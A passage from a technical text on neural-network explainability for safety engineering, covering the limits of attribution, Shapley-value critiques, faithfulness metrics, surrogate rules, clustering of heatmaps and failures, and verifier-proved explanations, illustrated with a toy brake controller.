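A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some network has that behaviour and that value. The network can behave as required near the input, while its behaviour somewhere between there and the baseline brings the attribution to the required value, as in the second controller.

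The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood, as a black image normally does. The class of possible networks must be able to combine any local behaviour with a few bends elsewhere, and ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods may do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether each method could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. On the three image datasets every method was close to guessing, but each feature there was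 a single pixel, which engineers rarely ask about.

Several cases escape the theorem. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour correctly. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The most general way out is to skip attribution and run the network on changed inputs. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as a feature, and an engineer wants to know whether changing that feature by up to δ can change the output by more than ε. With n randomly chosen changes, the probability of detecting such sensitivity is at least

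1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and there are no false alarms. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. The cost rises steeply when features vary together: for ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. That is affordable for an engineer in a laboratory, but probably not for a pilot waiting for an explanation.

### Shapley values for features that don't matter

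In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva attacked Shapley values from another direction. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. A made-up controller that sets braking force on a scale from 0 to 4 shows the problem:

| a | b | Braking force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
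| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the force is 1, and it stays at 1 whatever b reads, so sensor a alone is a sufficient reason and b is irrelevant. The Shapley calculation uses the average force over the rows that match the known readings. With no readings known, all four rows match and the average is 1.5. If a comes first, the average falls to 1, and learning b changes nothing. If b comes first, the average falls to 0.5, and learning a then raises it to 1. Averaged over the two orders, a's credit is 0 (from −0.5 and +0.5) and b's is −0.5 (from 0 and −1). The Shapley values therefore give all the credit to b, even though a alone determines the force here.

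*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the only irrelevant feature has the Shapley value with the largest magnitude. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports exact Shapley values for small standard datasets. On five of them, the values made it easy to mistake an irrelevant feature for an important one. On a sixth, where nearly all the features were relevant, the values were more trustworthy.

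How serious this is depends on the question being asked. Sensor b does affect the controller when sensor a reads 0, and Shapley values include those cases because they compare the decision with an average over other inputs. But Shapley values are a poor guide for an investigator who wants to know which reading determined this decision.

One of the corrections researchers have proposed to these scores is to set v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision, and to 0 otherwise. In the braking example at (1, 1), sensor a then gets 1 and sensor b gets 0. But each v(S) now requires a proof about all possible values of the other features.

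### Measuring faithfulness

The most common way to score attributions of images is to delete the pixels in order of importance and watch the output. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the procedure, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018:

1. Rank the pixels by their attributions.
2. For the deletion curve, replace them with a baseline value one after another, starting with the most important, and record the output at each step.
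3. For the insertion curve, start with the baseline image and restore the pixels in the same order.
4. Calculate the area under each curve. A good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. For the original brake network at a = 1 and b = 0.5, with a baseline of 0, the results are:

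| Order | Output during deletion | Output during insertion | Insertion area minus deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 |
| b, then a | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 |

Putting a first is better, as expected. The curves test only the order of the features. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all put a first at this input, so all three score 0.25 even though their attributions differ. The curves also depend on the baseline. If deleting a sensor means setting it to 0.5, the output stays at 1 throughout and both orders get the same score.

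Deletion has a more serious problem with images, because a photograph with a thousand black pixels scattered across it is unlike anything in the training data. If the network's confidence falls, the reason may be that information was lost or just that the picture looks strange. Blurring the pixels instead of blackening them, as Binder and colleagues did, keeps the picture closer to a natural one but removes less information. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the choice of baseline strongly affects which attribution method scores best. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* therefore evaluates methods with two kinds of replacement.

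Another test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), deletes the supposedly important features from the data and retrains the network so that it adapts to the gaps. If accuracy barely falls, the features were not important. However, the retrained network is not the one that made the decision. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), ROAR, insertion, deletion and a related metric usually rank attribution methods differently. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that some metrics work much like the methods they assess. A metric that alters patches of the input will tend to favour LIME, which also alters patches.

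Testing explanation methods on networks for which the correct explanation is already known avoids some of these difficulties. Yona and Greenfeld designed their task, so they knew which object a correct map should highlight, and Slack and colleagues knew that their biased classifier used only race. But such tasks are deliberately simple, and a method that succeeds on them may fail on a network that combines hundreds of cues.

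For a real network, researchers can change a feature and check whether the output responds as the attribution suggests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports this test on 116 features inside a language model. When the model being explained was a small neural network, SHAP and Integrated Gradients modestly predicted the size of the effects, with correlations of about 0.28, but no method tested on it significantly predicted whether an effect would be positive or negative. On this evidence, a SHAP value may help an engineer choose which features to examine first, but to learn whether a feature raises or lowers the output, the engineer has to change it and run the network again.

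## How is behaviour over a group of inputs explained?

Engineers can explain how a network behaves on thousands of inputs by calculating the average effect of each feature, fitting a simple model that imitates the network, or sorting the inputs into clusters and looking for what the inputs in each cluster have in common. Each method starts from a collection of inputs, and a different collection can give a different explanation of the same network.

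### Average effects

Partial dependence shows how the average output changes with one feature. For sensor a of the brake network, engineers take all n recorded inputs, replace every a with the same value v, leave each b as it was and average the outputs:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, bᵢ).

If the four on/off cases are equally frequent, sensor b is on in half of them. With sensor a off, the output is 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 0.5. With a on, the output is always 1. Partial dependence on sensor a therefore rises from 0.5 to 1 when a turns on.

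Switching a on adds 1 when b is off and nothing when b is on, so the average effect of 0.5 never occurs in any particular case. Engineers can see this if they draw a separate curve for each input, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, before averaging. In this example, half of the curves rise from 0 to 1 and the other half stay flat at 1.

Partial dependence also uses combinations of values that may never occur together. Suppose the readings vary evenly between 0 and 1 and both sensors always agree. To calculate PD(0.75), engineers still have to run the network on inputs such as a = 0.75 and b = 0.1. Accumulated local effects (ALE) largely avoid such combinations. Engineers divide the range of a into narrow intervals. In each interval they use only the inputs whose recorded a lies there, move a from the lower edge to the upper edge, and average the change in output. Then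 they add up these changes from the lowest interval to v:

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, bᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, bᵢ)],

where zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the edges of interval k and the inner sum covers the nₖ inputs inside it. (Software usually shifts the finished curve so that its mean is zero.) The table compares both methods with the simplest alternative, the average output of the recorded inputs at each reading. All values are changes from a = 0.

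| Reading a | Partial dependence | ALE | Average recorded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The average recorded output rises by 1 because b rises with a, so it attributes the effects of both sensors to a. ALE separates the two effects and becomes flat at 0.5, where the two readings together bring the output to its maximum. Partial dependence keeps rising beyond 0.5 because it includes the made-up inputs in which b is low.

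ALE describes sensor a better while both sensors work, but it leaves out the inputs that matter if b fails. With b stuck at 0, the output equals a and keeps rising to 1. Neither average shows this, so an engineer worried that b might fail should plot that case separately.

Attributions can be averaged too, and a common summary of SHAP values is the mean absolute value for each feature. In the four on/off cases, with (0, 0) as the baseline, both sensors get 0.375 and seem equally important. If the engineer looks only at the cases with b off, sensor a gets 0.5 and sensor b gets 0.

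### Splitting the inputs where effects differ

Regional or cohort methods look for such splits automatically. REPID grows a tree that divides the inputs so that the ICE curves within each part are more alike. For the brake network, it would split on b, because the curves with b off are all identical, as are those with b on. VINE clusters the curves themselves, and GADGET can consider several features at once. Other researchers choose the groups in advance and average SHAP values within each.

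Meng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CohEx*, point out a problem with averaging per-input explanations within a group. Methods like SHAP compare each input with a set of background data, and if that set includes inputs from outside the group, the network's behaviour there affects the result. The brake network shows how. When b is off, it behaves exactly like a network that ignores b and returns a. An explanation restricted to these cases should therefore be the same for both networks. But if all four on/off cases serve as background, the SHAP values at (1, 0) differ:

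| Background data | Brake network: a, b | Network that returns a: a, b |
|---|---|---|
| All four cases | 0.375, −0.125 | 0.5, 0 |
| Only the cases with b off | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

CohEx therefore recalculates the explanations whenever the groups change:

1. Choose k inputs at random as centres and assign every other input to the nearest one.
2. Explain each input again, using only the members of its own group as background data.
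3. Average the explanations within each group.
4. Move, add or remove centres so that the explanations within each group become more alike.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the grouping stops improving, then start again with new random centres and keep the best result.

The measure of improvement is the average squared distance between each input's explanation and its group's average explanation, plus a penalty for having too many groups.

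In a made-up medical example, a decision tree predicted a disease from age and family history. LIME scored age above family history for nearly every patient, so methods that left the LIME scores unchanged could not find a group in which family history mattered more, but CohEx did. Meng and colleagues also tested how much a model's behaviour outside a group affected the group's explanation, by randomising the model's outputs there. On a model that predicts bicycle rentals, the explanations changed by an average of 0.50 for CohEx and between 2.5 and 3.6 for the alternatives.

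However, CohEx does not form the same groups each time it runs. Meng and colleagues measured agreement between runs with the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. CohEx scored 44% on the bicycle data and 33% on a neural network that reads handwritten digits, while REPID scored 100% on both, probably because its tree makes the same splits whenever it gets the same scores. An engineer who runs CohEx twice may therefore get two different accounts of which features the network relies on for which inputs, even though each group's explanation is fairly stable once its members are fixed.

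One remedy for unstable groups is to keep only those that persist when the data change slightly. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) fits a simple local model for each of 157 cars in a fuel consumption dataset and groups the cars by clustering the models' coefficients. It repeats this 100 times with small random changes to the outputs, counts how often each pair of cars falls in the same cluster, and uses these counts to form three final groups.

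Groups can also help to explain a single decision without any made-up inputs. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) defines the value of a set of features S as

v(S) = average output of recorded inputs similar to this one in S − average output of all recorded inputs,

and divides the total among the features with the Shapley formula. This needs only recorded outputs, so it works even when nobody can run the network. But like conditional Shapley values, it can give credit to a sensor that the network ignores. The user also has to decide which values count as similar.

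### Surrogate trees and rule lists

A surrogate can describe a whole group of inputs in a form that people can read. Engineers run the network on a set of inputs, record its decisions, and fit a small tree or a list of rules to those decisions. They ignore the correct answers, because the surrogate has to copy the network's mistakes as well. If the network calls a traffic cone a helicopter, so should the surrogate. The usual measure of success is fidelity:

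fidelity = number of inputs on which surrogate and network agree / number of inputs tested.

*Integration of local and global features explanation with global rules extraction* (Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi, 2022) describes three ways to obtain the rules. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit a surrogate to its outputs. TREPAN, for instance, grows a decision tree and runs the network on extra inputs to decide where to split. Its splits can have the form "at least M of these N conditions hold", so for the four on/off cases of the brake network it could use the single rule "at least one of a and b is on". Decompositional methods derive rules for each node of the network and combine them layer by layer. Eclectic methods, such as ECLAIRE, do some of both. ECLAIRE first learns rules that link the values in each hidden layer to the output, then rewrites those rules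 in terms of the input features.

The size of a surrogate depends on what kind of rule it may use. With continuous readings, the brake network's boundary is the slanted line a + b = 0.5, but an ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time and can only approximate the line with steps. If both readings vary evenly between 0 and 1, a tree with m equal steps has 2m + 1 leaves and disagrees with the network on 6.25/m percent of inputs:

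| Steps | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 93.75% |
| 5 | 11 | 98.75% |
| 50 | 101 | 99.875% |

The tree with 101 leaves is hard to read and still not exact, although the network's own rule fits in one short sentence. Another way to keep a surrogate short is to limit its scope. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) mentions MUSE, which explains how a model behaves in subspaces defined by features of interest, such as an age range. Surrogates can also describe counterfactuals for a whole group. According to *ReasonX* (2026), T-CREx uses surrogate trees to learn rules describing which changes would alter the decision.

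Contreras and colleagues tried to shorten the rules ECLAIRE extracts from a network that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant. They ranked the 30 input features with other explanation methods, removed the low-ranked ones, retrained the network and then extracted the rules. These rules describe the retrained network, so a hospital still using the original would need separate evidence that the two behave alike.

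The test set was also small, with about 114 tumours, a fifth of the 569 in the dataset. Even if the rules agreed with the network on all of them, the disagreement rate on similar tumours could still be as high as about 2.6%, by the rule of three.

### A surrogate that fails when a sensor does

A surrogate can have high fidelity on recorded data and still contain a dangerous error. Suppose the brake network's records contain only moments when both sensors were on or both were off, because neither has failed yet. An engineer fits a surrogate to these records and gets the rule "brake when a is on".

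| a | b | Network | Surrogate | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no braking | no braking | yes |
| 1 | 1 | braking | braking | yes |
| 1 | 0 | braking | braking | no |
| 0 | 1 | braking | no braking | no |

The surrogate is 100% faithful to the network on the records. It is wrong only in a case the records don't include, when sensor a fails and sensor b detects the obstacle. The network brakes in that case, but the surrogate predicts that it won't. An engineer who believed the surrogate's rule might remove sensor b as unnecessary.

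More data of the same kind would not help. "Brake when b is on" and "brake when both are on" also fit the records perfectly, so the choice among the three rules is arbitrary. A few sensor failures in the data would hardly change this. If exactly one sensor is on in one of every 1,000 records, and it is equally often a or b, the surrogate still matches the network on 99.95% of the records. An algorithm designed to keep trees small is unlikely to add a branch for the remaining 0.05%.

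But the engineer does not have to wait for failures. The network gives an output for any input, so two extra runs, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), would expose the error. These inputs never appeared in the records, but they belong to the operating domain because a sensor failure is foreseeable. The half-grey photographs that LIME uses fall outside that domain, since no camera would normally produce them. Engineers should therefore choose a surrogate's inputs from the conditions the system could encounter in service, including those missing from the records.

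### Clustering heatmaps: the horse and the source tag

When the inputs are photographs, engineers usually have no short list of features from which to build a decision tree. Instead, they can explain many decisions separately and cluster the explanations. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues did this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The Clever Hans in the title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching people's reactions.

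SpRAy works as follows:

1. Use LRP to make a heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink all heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it, and record the links in a matrix W.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each heatmap.
5. Look for a sudden jump in the sorted eigenvalues, then inspect the clusters.

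If the heatmaps formed completely separate groups, the number of zero eigenvalues would equal the number of groups. In real data, a few links usually join the groups, which raises some of these eigenvalues slightly above zero. A jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue, for example, then suggests four clusters.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of objects. One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises hand-designed image features without a neural network. SpRAy found four clusters among this classifier's heatmaps for horses. In one cluster, the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, it responded to a source tag, a line of copyright text at the bottom of the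 picture.

About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag because they came from the same online collection. Researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing. The tag's effect was not visible in the accuracy figures either, because the Fisher vector classifier's average precision on horses was 80.45%, nearly the same as the 81.60% of a neural network that had learned to recognise the horses themselves.

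The heatmaps suggested that the tag mattered, and Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by editing pictures. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse when they removed the tag from the picture, and it classified a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output.

SpRAy revealed a different flaw in the neural network, which had learned to treat smooth blue strips along the edges of a picture as a sign of an aeroplane. The network needed square pictures, so the developers had filled the missing strips by repeating the edge pixels, which usually produces smooth blue ones when the picture shows an aeroplane in flight. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the flaw. When they filled the strips in other ways, the "aeroplane" score fell,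 most of all with random noise.

Clustering the photographs themselves instead of the heatmaps produced groups based on scene and colour, and the source tag did not stand out.

Comparing groups of inputs without heatmaps can also suggest the wrong cause. Both classifiers did better on horse pictures with hurdles, but the heatmaps showed that only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. The neural network responded to the horses, which these pictures showed from the front in mid-jump.

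### Grouping a vision network's failures

Safety engineers are often more interested in the inputs on which a network fails. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed HUDD, a method that groups these failures by cause. They worked with IEE, which makes car sensors. One of IEE's systems uses a camera on the instrument panel to determine which of eight directions the driver is looking in.

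HUDD begins with the test images on which the network was wrong and makes LRP heatmaps for its internal layers as well as its input. The internal layers are useful because they tend to ignore details like the background. For every layer, HUDD calculates the distance between each pair of heatmaps,

d(x, y) = √(Σᵢⱼ (Hᵢⱼ(x) − Hᵢⱼ(y))²),

after rescaling the values to lie between 0 and 1. It starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union increases the variation within clusters least. It stops where fewer clusters would make the groups much more mixed, and it keeps the layer whose clusters are the tightest. In the experiments of Fahmy and colleagues, this turned between 506 and 5,371 failures per network into 11 to 20 clusters. Engineers can then look at a few images from each cluster instead of thousands of heatmaps.

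The gaze network's clusters had several causes, which called for different remedies:

| What the failures have in common | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gaze is close to the border between two directions | Retrain with more such images |
| The eye looks straight at the middle, which is not one of the eight directions | Add a ninth output |
| The eye is closed | Add an output for closed eyes |
| The face is in an unlikely position, so the pupil is barely visible | Improve the simulator that makes the images |

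Failures with the same wrong output can have different causes. The network output "top centre" for some eyes that looked straight ahead and for others that looked just over the border into "top right". A table of wrong answers would have grouped these failures together.

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) explains how such clusters fit into safety analysis. Each cluster represents a situation in which the network is likely to fail. Engineers can estimate how often the situation will arise and how much harm it could do, and identify possible countermeasures. *HUDD* (2022), which describes the software, suggests a second camera at a different angle as one countermeasure.

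To retrain the network, engineers collect a new set of images, and HUDD selects those closest to the known failures. The number it picks for cluster i is

Uᵢ = 0.3 × T × (1 − accuracy) × (size of cluster i / number of failures),

where T is the size of the test set and 0.3 reflects the budget for labelling. With 10,000 test images, 90% accuracy and a cluster that contains a fifth of the failures, HUDD selects 0.3 × 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 60 images. People label these if necessary. HUDD then duplicates images at random until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes count as much as common ones, and continues training on the old and new images together. Across six networks, accuracy improved by up to 30.24 percentage points, more than with the other retraining methods that Fahmy and colleagues tried.

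The formula assumes that the new images contain the same mix of failures as the test set. HUDD can reveal a rare failure, but it can't form a cluster from a failure that never occurred in testing. The gaze simulator sampled head angles evenly between 160 and 220 degrees, so few images showed a head turned as far as possible. A network could therefore be accurate on average and still be unsafe when the driver turns her head that far.

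Two related methods address other limitations of HUDD. SAFE, by Attaoui, Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, does not need access to the network's internal layers. It extracts features from the failed images with a separate network already trained on everyday photographs, then clusters those features by finding dense regions. *CAFD* (2026) uses a similar approach to estimate how many distinct faults a set of failures represents, and cites experiments in which images in the same cluster failed for the same underlying reason.

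SEDE, by Fahmy, Pastore, Briand and a colleague at IEE, replaces the visual inspection. It searches for simulator settings that produce images resembling a cluster of real failures, then learns a rule for which settings cause failures. For the gaze network, such a rule might be that failures occur when the head angle exceeds 210 degrees. SEDE also uses the rule to generate simulator images for retraining.

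A cluster of 80 images is a list of points, and nobody can say for certain whether a new image belongs to it. Turning the list into a condition, such as "head angle above 210 degrees", gives a definite answer for any image whose head angle is known. *ReasonX* also distinguishes between lists and conditions.

HUDD clusters only failures, so a feature that the images in a cluster share may not be the cause of those failures. Suppose 300 of 400 failures happened at night. If three quarters of all test images were also taken at night, the failure rate is the same at night as by day, and darkness does not explain the failures. Engineers have to compare each cluster with images that have the same feature but that the network got right.

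### Slice discovery

Slice discovery makes this comparison directly. A slice is a subset of inputs with something in common, such as pedestrians in the rain, and the aim is to find slices on which the network does much worse than usual. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that uses vision-language models, which learn from images and their captions:

1. Run the network on all test images and note which it gets right.
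2. Convert each image x into a list of numbers eₓ with a vision-language model.
3. Subtract the average list of the image's class, which leaves eₓ − e_c.
4. Simplify the results and cluster them.
5. Show a collage from each cluster to a second model, which describes it in five words.

The subtraction in step 3 removes much of what all images of a class share, such as the general look of a pedestrian. The remaining numbers mostly reflect the surroundings, so the clusters tend to differ in weather, lighting or background. The five words are a guess at what the images have in common, and an engineer has to check that guess with new images that fit the description.

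*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) instead recommends grouping inputs into slices along dimensions that engineers have already used to define the operating domain. If a network does poorly on pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk, developers know what data to collect and can use the result directly in a safety argument. A cluster without a clear description offers neither benefit. However, predefined slices cover only known risks. Engineers would not list copyright text as a dimension of a horse detector's operating domain, for example, so automatic clustering is still necessary to find risks they did not anticipate.

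Vision-language models can also help locate an error within the network. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) distinguishes the encoder, which turns an image into internal features, from the head, which turns those features into a decision. For groups of correct and incorrect decisions, it measures how strongly the features match concepts that people can name. About 90% of the errors on adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network, arose in the encoder. The encoder accounted for about 40% of ordinary misclassifications and the head for 60%. Comparing a new input with these group patterns detected errors with 80% accuracy. The method could therefore supplement other monitoring in service, but it is not accurate enough to rely on alone.

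### Testing a group explanation

Engineers who search through many slices will find some that look weak by chance. If a network errs on 5% of all images, a slice of 50 should contain two or three errors, and the probability of seven or more is about 1.2%. Among 200 such slices, engineers can expect two or three with an error rate of at least 14%, even if the true error rate is 5% in every slice. They should use one set of images to find weak slices and a fresh set to measure the error rate in each.

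A new set of inputs drawn in the same way would not have exposed the faulty brake surrogate, though, because the sensors would have agreed there too. Engineers can test for this by shuffling one feature at a time. Randomly reassigning the recorded values of b among the inputs produces all four combinations of a and b. If both sensors are on in half of the recorded inputs, the surrogate's fidelity falls from 100% to about 75%. In a real system, shuffling also produces impossible inputs, so an engineer has to decide which disagreements could happen in service.

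It also helps to report fidelity separately for each part of the operating domain, including rare conditions and sensor failures, because a single overall figure mostly reflects the common cases. For clusters and regional explanations, engineers can redraw the sample, change the random seed or vary the number of groups to check whether the same inputs stay together. A safety argument should not depend on two inputs being alike if they share a group in only half of the runs.

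A group can be stable and still be explained wrongly. A classifier that relies on copyright text will probably produce the same clusters every time, but someone may describe one of them as "horses in a field". The most direct test is to change only the supposed cause, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag and the blue strips. Developers of a gaze detector could similarly render the same eye at several head angles.

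Engineers can also search for inputs on which a surrogate and the network disagree. They start from inputs near the surrogate's boundaries, or from foreseeable failures, and change them step by step until the two give different decisions. Each disagreement shows where the surrogate needs another branch or a narrower scope. If the search finds none, there is some evidence that the surrogate matches the network, but only a proof can rule out disagreement on untested inputs.

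## Which explanations can be proved?

Tests on sampled inputs can miss inputs where an explanation fails, but a neural network verifier can sometimes prove that there are none. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs (possibly infinite) and a claim about the output, and tries to prove that the claim holds for every input in the set. Engineers can use one to prove that certain features were enough to determine a single decision, or that a rule holds throughout a region of inputs.

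### How a verifier works

A verifier can prove the claim, find an input that violates it (a counterexample), or stop without an answer, usually because it runs out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes the standard procedure, branch-and-bound, which alternates between calculating bounds and splitting the problem into cases.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the toy brake controller, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), brakes whenever a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.3 and 0.5. The verifier passes these ranges through the network. The sum 1 − a − b lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the ReLU gives a value between 0 and 0.3, and y lies between 0.7 and 1. This is always above the threshold of 0.5, so the car brakes on every input in the set. For a network with several outputs, the verifier calculates a lower bound on the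 gap between the winning score and the others. If the bound is above zero, the decision is the same for every input in the set.

Bounds can be too loose to settle a claim. The network |h| = ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) computes the vertical separation of two aircraft. If h lies between −200 and 200 feet, each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 200, so the bounds allow a separation of up to 400 feet because they don't account for the fact that only one ReLU can be positive at a time. To prove that the separation never exceeds 250 feet, the verifier splits the problem by the sign of h. The second ReLU is zero when h is at least 0, and the first is zero when h is negative, so the sum is at most 200 feet in both cases.

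Each split can double the number of cases, so computing time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. A small set of inputs helps because many ReLUs then stay either on or off for the whole set and need no split.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues used on ACAS Xu, is both. Some faster verifiers calculate bounds without splitting the problem into cases, so they are still sound but fail to prove some true claims.

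### Freeing one feature at a time

With a verifier, engineers can find a minimal sufficient reason for a decision, meaning a set of features that guarantees the decision and from which they can't remove any feature. Bassan and colleagues describe a simple deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether the decision stays the same for all values of the free features.
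3. If it does, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

The features that are still fixed at the end form the explanation. One pass is enough, because freeing more features only adds inputs on which the decision might change, so a feature that had to stay fixed early on would also have to stay fixed later.

For the brake controller at (1, 1), the result depends on the order:

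| Order | First check | Second check | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | With b = 1, the car brakes for every a, so a stays free | With both free, the car does not brake at (0, 0), so b stays fixed | {b} |
| b, then a | With a = 1, the car brakes for every b, so b stays free | With both free, the car does not brake at (0, 0), so a stays fixed | {a} |

Both explanations are correct, but an investigator who runs the algorithm once sees only one. Each fixed feature also comes with a counterexample, here (0, 0), which the investigator can use as a counterfactual.

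If free features may take any value, the explanation of a complex network often includes nearly the whole input. Researchers therefore usually let each free feature move by at most a chosen amount, ε. At (1, 1), the car keeps braking unless both brake readings fall by more than 0.75. With ε = 0.5, the algorithm can free both sensors, so the explanation is empty. With ε = 0.8, the explanation is again {a} or {b}. A proved explanation is therefore incomplete without the value of ε.

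### Proofs about words

In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) explained networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. The networks represent each word as a list of five numbers, called its embedding, and words with similar effects on the classification tend to have similar embeddings. When the free words' embeddings could move by up to ε = 0.1, the smallest explanation of one ten-word review was the whole review. In most experiments, La Malfa and colleagues therefore let each free word vary within the smallest box that contained the embeddings of its k nearest words, with k often 15 or 25.

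Their Optimal Robust Explanations are the sufficient sets with the lowest total penalty, where the user assigns a penalty to each word. If all penalties are equal, these are the sets with the fewest words. One of their algorithms collects counterexamples. For each counterexample, a valid explanation must contain at least one of the words it changes. The algorithm chooses the set with the lowest total penalty that meets this condition for all counterexamples found so far, and the verifier checks whether the set is sufficient. If it isn't, the verifier supplies another counterexample. For the brake controller, the counterexample (0, 0) changes both readings, so the algorithm tries one sensor, and the verifier confirms that it is sufficient.

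La Malfa and colleagues tested 40 texts of up to 100 words from each of three datasets, on networks with up to six layers and about 20,000 parameters. In one comparison, the faster algorithm's run time rose from about 8 seconds at ε = 0.01 to 42 minutes at ε = 0.1, with a spread nearly as large as these figures. Some other runs hit a two-hour limit.

The explanations helped identify faults. One network classified the review "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative because it relied on the word "not" and did not account for the double negation. La Malfa and colleagues also searched for explanations that contained no proper names. For some reviews none existed, which proves that changing the names alone, within the permitted boxes, could flip the decision.

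They also checked explanations from Anchors, a method that uses samples to find features that almost always preserve a decision. On film reviews, Anchors' explanations of a fully connected network preserved the decision in 99.6% of sampled changes on average, but only 12.5% of the explanations passed the verifier's check. None passed for a convolutional network. Anchors is not claimed to give such guarantees, so this comparison is harsh. A box around several embeddings also contains points that match no word, so some of the verifier's counterexamples may correspond to no possible text.

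### Proofs about pixels

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, applied the deletion algorithm to images. They first changed each pixel separately to see how much the network's confidence fell, then freed the pixels in order from least to most sensitive. This gave smaller explanations than a random order:

| | Handwritten digits (ε = 5%) | Traffic signs (ε = 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in explanation, sensitivity order | 181 | 357 |
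| Pixels in explanation, random order | 294 | 384 |
| Time, sensitivity order | 175 seconds | 854 seconds |

An incomplete verifier took only 106 seconds per digit, but its explanations contained 331 pixels because it could not prove that some harmless pixels were harmless.

A digit image has 784 pixels, so even the smaller explanations cover nearly a quarter of it. Many of the pixels in these explanations are in the empty background. Recognising a 2 depends on the white pixels of the digit, but also on some background pixels staying dark, because white there could make the image a 0 or a 3. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would give those background pixels an attribution of zero.

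Wu and colleagues also explained a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, using a 27 × 54 pixel image from a wing camera. The verifier has to prove that this estimate changes by no more than a set amount. The explanations included the centreline, a more distant line, and bare tarmac at the bottom of the picture, which the network apparently uses to detect whether a line is present.

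The proofs for the 5% explanations allow changes only to pixels outside each explanation, while a change in brightness, for example from different weather, also affects the pixels inside it. The proofs therefore don't support Wu and colleagues' suggestion, based on these explanations, that modest changes in brightness will not compromise taxiing. A proof about brightness would need a set of inputs in which all the pixels become lighter or darker together.

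### From one input to a region

Fixing a feature at its exact value is often stricter than necessary. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) replaces fixed values with regions. In one example, two features can vary as long as the first is at least 3 and exceeds the second by at least 1. A similar explanation of the brake controller at (1, 1) would be a + b ≥ 0.5, which also explains every other decision to brake.

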